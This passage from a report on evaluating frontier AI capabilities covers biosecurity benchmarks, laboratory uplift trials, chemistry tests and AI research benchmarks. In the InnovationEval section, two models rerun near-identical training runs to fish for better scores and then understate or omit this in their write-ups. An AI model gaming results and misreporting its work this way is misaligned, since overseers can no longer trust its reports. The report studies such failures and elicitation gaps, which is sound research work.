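| DNA design | Designs a DNA sequence that beats one from Ledidi, a free design program | 13.7% | 90% |

In the capsid test, the model gets 5,000 labelled examples, a computer with an AI chip, Python and web search, which is most of what a human analyst would want. It then predicts scores for 1,000 new variants. The test grades these predictions by rank correlation, so a lucky choice of format doesn't raise the result. A simple baseline using a specialised protein model scores 0.288. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, so either both models are near the limit of what the data allow or they share a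 weakness.

The binding result is harder to interpret. Only one of the five candidates works, but the model doesn't know that. OpenAI fixed the number at one because working proteins are rare in practice, and to prevent shortcuts such as grouping similar candidates. A person who knew the number could guess at random and be right 20 percent of the time, or at least once in four attempts 59 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored zero. If a correct answer means naming exactly the one protein that binds, the models must often have named several or none. Telling the model that only one candidate works might then lift its score far above the 30 percent warning level without adding to its knowledge of biology. The gap between 7.6 and 30 percent is therefore a poor measure of how much biology the model lacks.

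OpenAI lists tools for the capsid and binding tests but none for DNA design. If the model had to write its sequences unaided, the test measured an approach that few users would take, since Ledidi is free. An agent that could run Ledidi would start with sequences about as good as its competitor's and could then try to improve them. Re-running the test with Ledidi installed would take little work and would probably be the most informative elicitation experiment for these three tests.

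In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an agent has to rebuild a biological AI tool after reading scientific papers about it. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82 percent, and a "railfree" version of it, with no safety filters or trained refusals, reached 85 percent. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9 and 106.6 percent across tasks, so at least one of its rebuilt tools outperformed the original.

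A refusal can hide more of a model's ability in a long task than in a quiz, where it affects only one question. On ABLE, a protein-design test that runs from finding a structure to checking the finished design, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results on every task it attempted but refused the highest-level planning steps. If every later step depends on the plan, testers can't measure the model's ability on those steps unless they supply the plan themselves.

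### The GPT-6.2 evaluations

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the models. Besides the tests that count towards OpenAI's ratings, the card includes several exploratory tests, which cover parts of research that question sets leave out. Turner (2026) quotes these exploratory tests at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

Sequitur Research ran the longest test. In a computer simulation, it asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance once a run started.

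A question set could test each of these steps separately, for instance by describing an instrument fault and asking for the cause. In the simulation, the model has to notice the fault without being told, and a mistake early in the run affects everything that follows. As with cyber ranges, a model could answer nearly every separate question correctly and still rarely finish the whole job.

A simulation also lets testers repeat a long experiment quickly with different scaffolds, as they do in cyber tests. But the result depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces failures. Sequitur assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so a high score would be little evidence of what someone could do in an ordinary lab. OpenAI has not decided what score would be concerning, so the test can't yet show that a model lacks a concerning level of capability either.

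Two other tests concern scientific judgement. In Bio-Probe, the model reads a hypothesis and the details of an experiment, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results by seven academics, so the model can't have memorised them. The sample is small, though. If each result were a yes-or-no question, random guessing would get at least 14 right about 9 percent of the time. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent a new method for a prediction task in computational biology, such as estimating a protein's stability. The benchmark grades the method's accuracy and novelty separately, so a model can't earn full credit by running a standard program well.

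OpenAI also invited two leading pandemic scientists to try to draw new threat ideas from a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". However, OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an early-stage attacker without specialist knowledge. A specialist who steers the model closely could draw out much more capability, but this exercise did not measure that.

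### Proteins that GPT-6 designed

A week after releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI published laboratory results for proteins that its models had helped design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models reasoned and wrote general-purpose code, without calling specialised biology models to produce the designs.

In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five medical targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to make. Onava, a protein company, tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19 percent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

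The success rate also varied a lot by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes on one target and one on another. If OpenAI split the designs evenly across targets, the chance of at least one success in ten designs would be about 96 percent for the first target and 14 percent for the second.

The second experiment was easier, because the model only had to redesign parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops in six small antibodies, 128 attached to their target (70 percent). Of another 272 designs based on five therapeutic antibodies, 179 attached to theirs (66 percent).

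A question-and-answer test would have missed most of this. For one target, the model first suggested two ways the proteins might fit together, which a written test could have graded. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would make the fit work. Without a computer, it couldn't have done that exploration, and its score would have depended on how plausible its initial suggestions sounded.

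A badly chosen written test might even have led an examiner to underestimate the ability of OpenAI's models to design proteins. The models remain weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, so that task would have been a poor measure of their protein skills in general. They did well on other computer-based tasks. OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded in 43.7 percent of designs that had to include a specified structural feature, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, though GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

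These results don't demonstrate that earlier tests missed capability, because OpenAI tested newer models on new tasks, which combines the effects of better models and better tests. To measure how much earlier tests had missed, OpenAI would need to give an older model, such as GPT-5.6, the same code tools and send its designs to the same laboratory. The final success rate also depended partly on the specialised models that wrote the sequences and filtered the candidates. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a useful protein, which must also be stable, specific, safe and biologically active. These experiments didn't establish those properties.

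Even a 10.9 percent success rate can be useful to someone with a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs, while someone who can make only two or three would usually end up with nothing. A single warning score can't suit both users. OpenAI set the 30 percent warning score in its binding test partly because the chance of failure grows with each step of a project, but a laboratory that can screen many candidates at one step avoids much of that added risk.

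### Chemistry

Developers publish far less about chemistry than about biology. OpenAI regards biological threats as potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biology tests and uses them to judge the combined biological and chemical category. The three Critical-level tests for GPT-5.6 all concern proteins or DNA. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI groups its tests under high and critical "biological capabilities", with no matching group for chemistry.

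The pattern holds for a model aimed at the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", and all eight names refer to biology or laboratory procedures. Medicinal chemistry appears among the beneficial capabilities. OpenAI evidently can test chemistry, but it uses those results to show the model's benefits. An outside review, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), also combines the two fields, comparing OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reports under a single "ChemBio" label.

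The UK AI Security Institute reports chemistry separately from biology. By late 2025, models had a smaller lead on its general chemistry questions than in biology, but they were catching up quickly. The expert baseline for troubleshooting was 38 percent in chemistry and 44 percent in biology. The institute has not published how much prompting, search or removing refusals changed the chemistry scores, so the refusal and scaffold comparisons above have no chemistry counterpart.

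Tools probably matter more in chemistry than these question sets suggest. A language model can easily miscount atoms or misread the text notation for a molecule, but ordinary software handles both tasks reliably. In 2023, Bran, Cox and colleagues built ChemCrow, a system that connects GPT-4 to a set of chemistry programs. Expert chemists judged its answers more accurate than those of GPT-4 alone, especially on harder tasks. But when GPT-4 did the grading, it could not reliably tell its own wrong answers from ChemCrow's better ones. An automatic grader can therefore hide the benefit of tools. ChemCrow's evaluation used a small set of general chemistry tasks, so it doesn't show how much tools would raise scores on a hazard test.

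In OpenAI's recent protein study, GPT-6.2 scored 93 percent at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, compared with 50 percent for DiffDock-L, a specialised model. OpenAI warns that memorised answers may have affected scores on some of the study's benchmarks. Without a test on unpublished molecules, it's unclear how much of the 93 percent reflects skill rather than memorisation.

Using biology to represent chemistry is fairly safe when the biology result is high. If models are better at biology, they reach the High level in biology first, and the combined rating triggers stronger safeguards for both. It is less safe when the result is low, because a model could fail at designing proteins and DNA and still be very good at designing small molecules. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 was below Critical for the whole category, but the three design tests would not detect skill with small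 molecules, however well OpenAI elicited the model's capabilities.

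## What do trials with people in a laboratory reveal that written tests do not?

A written test measures a model's answers. Someone who wants to grow cells or assemble DNA also has to ask the right questions, notice bad answers and do the work by hand. Researchers study all of this together in uplift trials, which compare people who get help from a model with people who do not.

An uplift trial can understate what people could achieve with a model. A participant's success depends on what the model can do, how much of that the participant draws out, and how well the participant does the lab work. A poor result can come from any of these, and better elicitation would not fix all of them.

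### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest such trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

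Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. There were five tasks:

- measuring tiny volumes accurately with a pipette
- keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture)
- assembling two plasmids from DNA fragments (molecular cloning)
- making cells produce a harmless virus
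- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, a proxy for building a virus from its genetic code. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and, after its release, GPT-5. The developers had switched off the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

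Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group. The table combines the ratios from Hong and colleagues with the task success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
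| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. These are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who got ahead early in a task also tended to be ahead later.

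### Why the null result is weak evidence of no effect

The interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate, that range is consistent with AI lowering the rate to as little as about 1.6 percent or raising it to as much as about 17 percent. With two more successes, the AI group would have had a higher success rate than the internet group.

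Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, far higher than the rates it saw. At the observed rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. The trial therefore had a 64 percent chance of producing a non-significant result even if AI had doubled the odds, compared with about 95 percent if AI had no effect. Someone who initially considered those two possibilities equally likely should still give the doubling about a 40 percent chance after learning only that the result was not significant. The actual counts, in which the AI group did slightly worse, lower that figure further.

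The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results came out. The median prediction was 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The upper end of the trial's interval for the difference was a gain of 6.9 points. Virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it.

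After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned one, but it uses more of the data. A modest benefit seems most likely to me.

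### Wrong plans as well as unpractised hands

The cloning results at first suggested that the main obstacle was bench skill. Hong and colleagues recorded 60 people in the AI group as requesting materials, 56 of them correctly, but only 12 produced both plasmids. The other 44 seemed to have the right materials but be unable to use them.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, gives a different account, based on participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments, only some of which were correct. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments and another four used the right fragments with the wrong assembly method, which left only 29 with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent,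 about twice the 21 percent from the original count.

Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 48 percent had a workable plan, and 41 percent of those succeeded at the bench, so planning and bench work were about equally large obstacles. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and the same 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished, or 32 percent of the AI group, well above the internet group's 18 percent. This estimate is probably optimistic, since people who planned carefully may also have worked more carefully.

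In the transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect advice about choosing fragments, although the task should have suited a language model because it requires only a close reading of DNA sequences and no laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did.

The newer models' better advice mostly reflects progress in AI, but the 2025 models' trouble with poor prompts shows headroom, because a more skilled user could have got better advice from the same models.

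### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Many people expect tacit knowledge, such as a feel for whether cells look healthy, to stop a novice from making a biological weapon even with perfect written advice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that manual techniques like pipetting take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

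They point out that about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. But most of them presumably have teachers, so their success is weak evidence of what someone could do alone.

The Active Site trial is a better test because nobody taught the participants. Even without AI, 78 percent passed the pipetting task and 55 percent kept cells alive through three rounds of growth. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. These results support Jia and colleagues on individual basic skills, but less so on the whole job, since only about 6 percent of all participants completed the core sequence in eight weeks.

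The reanalysis weakens the tacit-knowledge argument without refuting it. Many cloning failures began with a bad plan, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

### Other trials

The benefit of AI is clearer when people do the whole task on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.4. The headline figure of 4.16 (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio.

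The exception was a long virology task, on which the AI group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so they mostly had to interpret it rather than find it. If that explains the result, part of AI's benefit on other tasks may come from helping people find the right source, and a trial that supplies the source would not measure that part.

Trials of written planning have had more varied results. In 2024 OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. With GPT-4, the PhDs' plans scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' plans 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. A RAND study that year found little difference between plans made with and without AI. Its participants used models with their normal safeguards and struggled with refusals, whereas OpenAI had supplied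 a research version with fewer restrictions. In 2026 Anthropic reported a significant benefit for PhD-level biologists, who scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable. Newer models probably explain much of the change since 2024, but the earlier studies also show that refusals and users' expertise can affect the results.

Evidence from physical laboratories is more limited. Los Alamos National Laboratory randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups for a three-day task, which was to get bacteria to produce a protein. The group with OpenAI's o1 did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With five people per group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

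The UK AI Security Institute reports more positive results from its internal studies, in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success. In their trial, heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the two findings are compatible. Neither finding shows that asking more questions causes success, because motivated people may both ask more and practise more.

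### What better elicitation could change

A null result may mean that the model is too weak, that users cannot get enough useful help from it, or that the physical work is too hard. Better elicitation would help most with the second problem. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, at least on the OpenAI and Google services whose records Active Site could check. Novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Longer training could help, as could software that prompts users for a photograph or checks their plan before they begin.

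People in the AI group each used between almost zero and 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks, far below the 50 million that AISI allows for one attempt at a hacking task. The comparison is rough, because AISI's count also includes text that the model rereads.

Elicitation can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, though it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. For example, a language model that misreads a DNA sequence might do much better with ordinary sequence-analysis software. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments. With such an agent, a novice might avoid many of the planning errors in the Active Site trial without learning to write better prompts.

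Physical difficulty would change least. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show a hand movement that text describes badly. Trained scientists also seem to benefit less from AI in laboratory work than in other research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this pattern among researchers who used AI heavily. Inexperience with AI or with laboratories is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

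A future trial could add two groups of novices to separate three possible limits on their success: their lab skills, their skill at questioning the model, and the model itself. The first group would receive a correct plan written by an expert, and its success rate would show how well novices can do with good advice. The second would have a skilled user question the model for them. If the second group did much better than novices with ordinary access, the difference would measure headroom, meaning the help that novices fail to get from the model on their own. If the second group still did much worse than the first, the model would be the main limit.

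### When the threat is a novice

One reply, which is correct but incomplete, is that a novice's clumsy use of AI should count. If the worry is an untrained person with a chatbot, a trial should measure what such people achieve, and a skilled prompter's score would exaggerate the danger.

But some novices may be more of a concern than the average one. Five people completed the core sequence without any AI, and a developer may need to know how much AI would help people like them. An attacker could also practise for longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for advice, all of which Active Site prohibited. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors adds that it could take months for others to build tools that make a model more useful. With those tools, the same novices might get further with the same model.

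Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. A novice acting alone would not have these advantages. Overall, the trial could overstate or understate real-world success.

The reply also applies only to novices. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, and in its commentary METR calls for trials with expert teams. Experts can spot a wrong answer and already have the bench skills whose absence held many participants back. A null result with novices is therefore weak evidence that a model falls below a threshold that concerns expert teams, such as Anthropic's for novel weapons.

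## Why might tests of autonomous AI research carry the largest headroom?

In AI research, the expert team that matters most is the developer. Its thresholds concern what it could do with its own model, engineers and thousands of chips, and outside testers have only a fraction of those resources. Real projects also last weeks or months, far longer than most tests. Both are reasons to expect the tests to miss a lot of capability. But AI companies use their models for research every day, so they see many more failures in real work than anyone sees in weapons development.

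### From hours of engineering to whole projects

In November 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering problems, such as speeding up a piece of low-level chip code. A person or an AI agent starts with a working solution and tries to improve its score. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The two-hour results alone would therefore have been misleading about longer work.

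PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has longer tasks. An agent has to reproduce one of 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, which means writing the code and running the experiments.

In OpenAI's PaperBench runs, changing a simple scaffold nearly doubled the score of its o1 model, from about 13 to about 24 percent of the available marks. The revised scaffold removed the option of finishing early and told the model to work one step at a time. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21 to 16 percent, so a scaffold that helps one model can lower another's score.

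In both benchmarks the testers choose the goal, but a researcher also has to decide what is worth trying. METR's main task set has the same limitation, since it consists of self-contained tasks that software can grade. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than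 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on complete projects in July 2026 (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, though the outcome is consistent with METR's.

### If models had as much labour as people

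Joel Becker, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), argues that testers often give models far less labour than a person would need for the same task. Becker, who works at METR, calls a budget adequate if the model can spend tokens until its performance levels off. For people who care about cost, the budget is adequate once the model has spent more than a human would cost. Several tests of AI research fall well short of this:

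| Test | The agent's work | What the agent gets | The human comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaperBench | Reproduce a published paper | A quarter of the time people get | PhDs, taking their best of three attempts, score about twice as high as the best agent |
| PostTrainBench | Train a basic language model to do well on a benchmark | Up to 10 hours on one chip, though several models stop after 2 to 4 | The official versions of the same models, which cost orders of magnitude more |
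| WeirdML | Solve one of 19 unusual machine-learning problems | A few dollars at most | An estimated few hours of work, worth hundreds of dollars |

A $3 WeirdML run on a problem that would take $300 of human work uses 1 percent of the human budget. Becker thinks recent models might get nearly everything right on that benchmark if they were given the same budget as people.

RE-Bench is Becker's main example of how such expectations can go wrong. The METR team thought the problems were far beyond the models of the time and expected scores to level off as the agents made more attempts, but the scores kept rising. The score within a single attempt usually did level off, so the gains came from making many shorter attempts and keeping the best one. A simple scaffold can do this on RE-Bench because the agent can see its score while it works.

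The gains from repetition shrink as attempts accumulate. If the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The first ten attempts therefore add nearly as much as the next 990. For larger gains, an agent has to learn from its earlier attempts.

Some of Becker's evidence is weaker than the RE-Bench curves. On PostTrainBench, longer runs are associated with higher scores, but this may be because more capable models keep working for longer. If so, the association doesn't show that a model that stops after three hours would improve if the scaffold made it continue. The PaperBench runs test this more directly, and making the models continue helped o1 but hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

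Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, allows up to a billion tokens per run in its MirrorCode benchmark, where a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing the source code. That is 20 times AISI's limit for a hacking task. But in AISI's examples, a week of human work corresponds to billions of tokens, so even this budget may be too small for a project lasting months.

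MirrorCode is also a favourable case for large budgets, because an agent can split a program into parts and check each part's behaviour against the original. The tasks Becker considers best suited to more tokens include large software projects that divide into parts and machine-learning experiments where it helps to try many options that each take few resources. He doesn't know where the limits are for other work.

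### Experiments that testers cannot afford to repeat

Many research experiments are expensive and slow. AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 each on average, so repeating them under several setups is affordable. InnovationEval, a newer Epoch AI test that covers a whole research project, gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) for a single problem. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, one attempt costs $6,000, excluding the model's tokens. Ten attempts with each of five scaffolds would cost $300,000.

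Time is as much a constraint as money. If a training run takes two days and each one depends on the last, an agent with two weeks can learn from seven results, while a researcher with six months can learn from about 90. Running experiments side by side helps only when the agent can plan them all in advance.

A tester who has tried only one scaffold at one budget can't tell how much headroom remains. For shorter tasks, METR usually chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Ordinary testing budgets are too small to do this with projects as large as InnovationEval's.

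Developers can afford far more. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, according to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the figure reaches $23,000 a day for some researchers. At that rate, one researcher would use $460,000 of AI over 20 working days, more than the chips for the hypothetical programme of 50 attempts would cost.

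Outsiders also lack the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough claim that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. Even if that figure is wrong, the companies almost certainly use more.

So an outside test can have very large headroom relative to the developer. The developer's own headroom may be much smaller, because the developer already uses the model with most of the resources that an outside tester lacks.

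### One whole project: InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on inventing a new training method. Epoch compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. SDPO came from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen, and neither had internet access. The models started from a strong existing method and had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to do next.

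GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but its method made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and counted only improvements within the task's scope. The method also seems to be a copy of earlier ones. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs, knowing that some would look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely.

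Picking the best score from several runs involves the same arithmetic as repeated attempts on RE-Bench, but here the result is misleading. The best score usually belongs to a better solution only if the attempts produced different solutions. If ten runs of one useless method differ only by chance, the best will still look about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. A larger budget for such reruns would have raised the reported scores without improving the method, so testers who give agents more resources also need to check the results on fresh runs.

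Owen and Bye also tried easier versions. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper, and in a separate experiment Fable 5 received the paper's text. None of the three models matched the original result. Astra scored highest, working from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments produced negative results.

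These versions are better evidence of headroom than the headline result, because the models fell short in carrying out a good idea even when they already had one. Fable 5.1's decision to stop resembles the early finishing that held back o1 on PaperBench. A scaffold that made the agent find out why an experiment had failed before dropping the method might help, and re-running the same model with it would measure any improvement. The 15 percent is therefore a lower bound, based on one problem and two models.

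### What developers see in daily use

The first argument against large headroom comes from how AI companies use agents in their own research. According to the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. The researchers have strong incentives to get good work out of these agents, and when one fails they can rewrite the instructions, add tools or let it run for longer.

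The results, however, are mixed. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

A shortage of labour can't easily explain these failures. At $2,400 a day, the median researcher's AI use would cost $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which is comparable to a very good salary. Becker's objection applies much less here than it does to many benchmarks.

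However, daily use isn't a careful elicitation experiment. A researcher whose agent fails on a two-hour task will often do the task themselves, because improving the scaffold might take two days. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices change as the agents improve. The rise from 23 to 46 percent combines newer models, better tools and a changing mix of tasks, so it doesn't demonstrate an elicitation gap.

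It also matters whether an agent works unaided. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails more than half of the shorter tasks on its own may do much better when a researcher corrects it every hour. Developers have plenty of this help, which is a powerful form of elicitation, but success that depends on it doesn't meet the threshold for full automation because people are still doing part of the work.

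### Failed projects and faster progress

Results from inside Anthropic look quite different from InnovationEval's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on staff interviews and internal company data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports its main conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

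Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

How could models fail at a whole project and still help to double the pace of research? One explanation is that people supply the parts the models do badly. Suppose models speed up a share f of the work by a factor g and leave the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then

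S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/g)

If engineering and running experiments make up 60 percent of the work and models make that part six times faster, research goes twice as fast. If that part took no time, research would still go only 2.5 times as fast, because people would do the remaining 40 percent at the old speed. The figures are invented, and real research also depends on the supply of chips, but the example shows how a company can double its pace with models that can't complete a project alone.

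METR (2026) had raised a version of this point in its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any domain was very low. METR objected that the argument overlooked how AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

METR also criticised the staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, saying that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. So a company can measure a model's capabilities poorly even if its staff use the model all day.

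METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of its own later tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key domain. The October assessment covered newer models and was about acceleration, so it doesn't contradict the February finding, which was about full automation.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp rise in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and some rise in mathematical results by August 2026, but no dramatic change in the public record of optimisations, meaning faster or more efficient methods. AI companies may well be keeping such discoveries secret, since a better way to train models is most valuable to a company when its competitors don't know it.

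### Scores that are too high

A test has headroom only if it understates what a model can do, but tests with automatic scoring can also overstate it. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, a model's code has to pass automatic tests. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 study which found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing code written by recent agents. A benchmark score of 80 percent could then correspond to about 40 percent of tasks done to the maintainers' standard.

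That comparison slightly understates the agents' performance, because maintainers also reject some code written by people. If they accept 75 percent of human code and 50 percent of the agents' passing code, the agents' acceptance rate is two-thirds of the human rate. METR also noted that benchmark scores may overstate how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback". With a reviewer's comments, an agent might fix some of the rejected code in minutes. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much finished work an agent produces while understating what the model could do with feedback.

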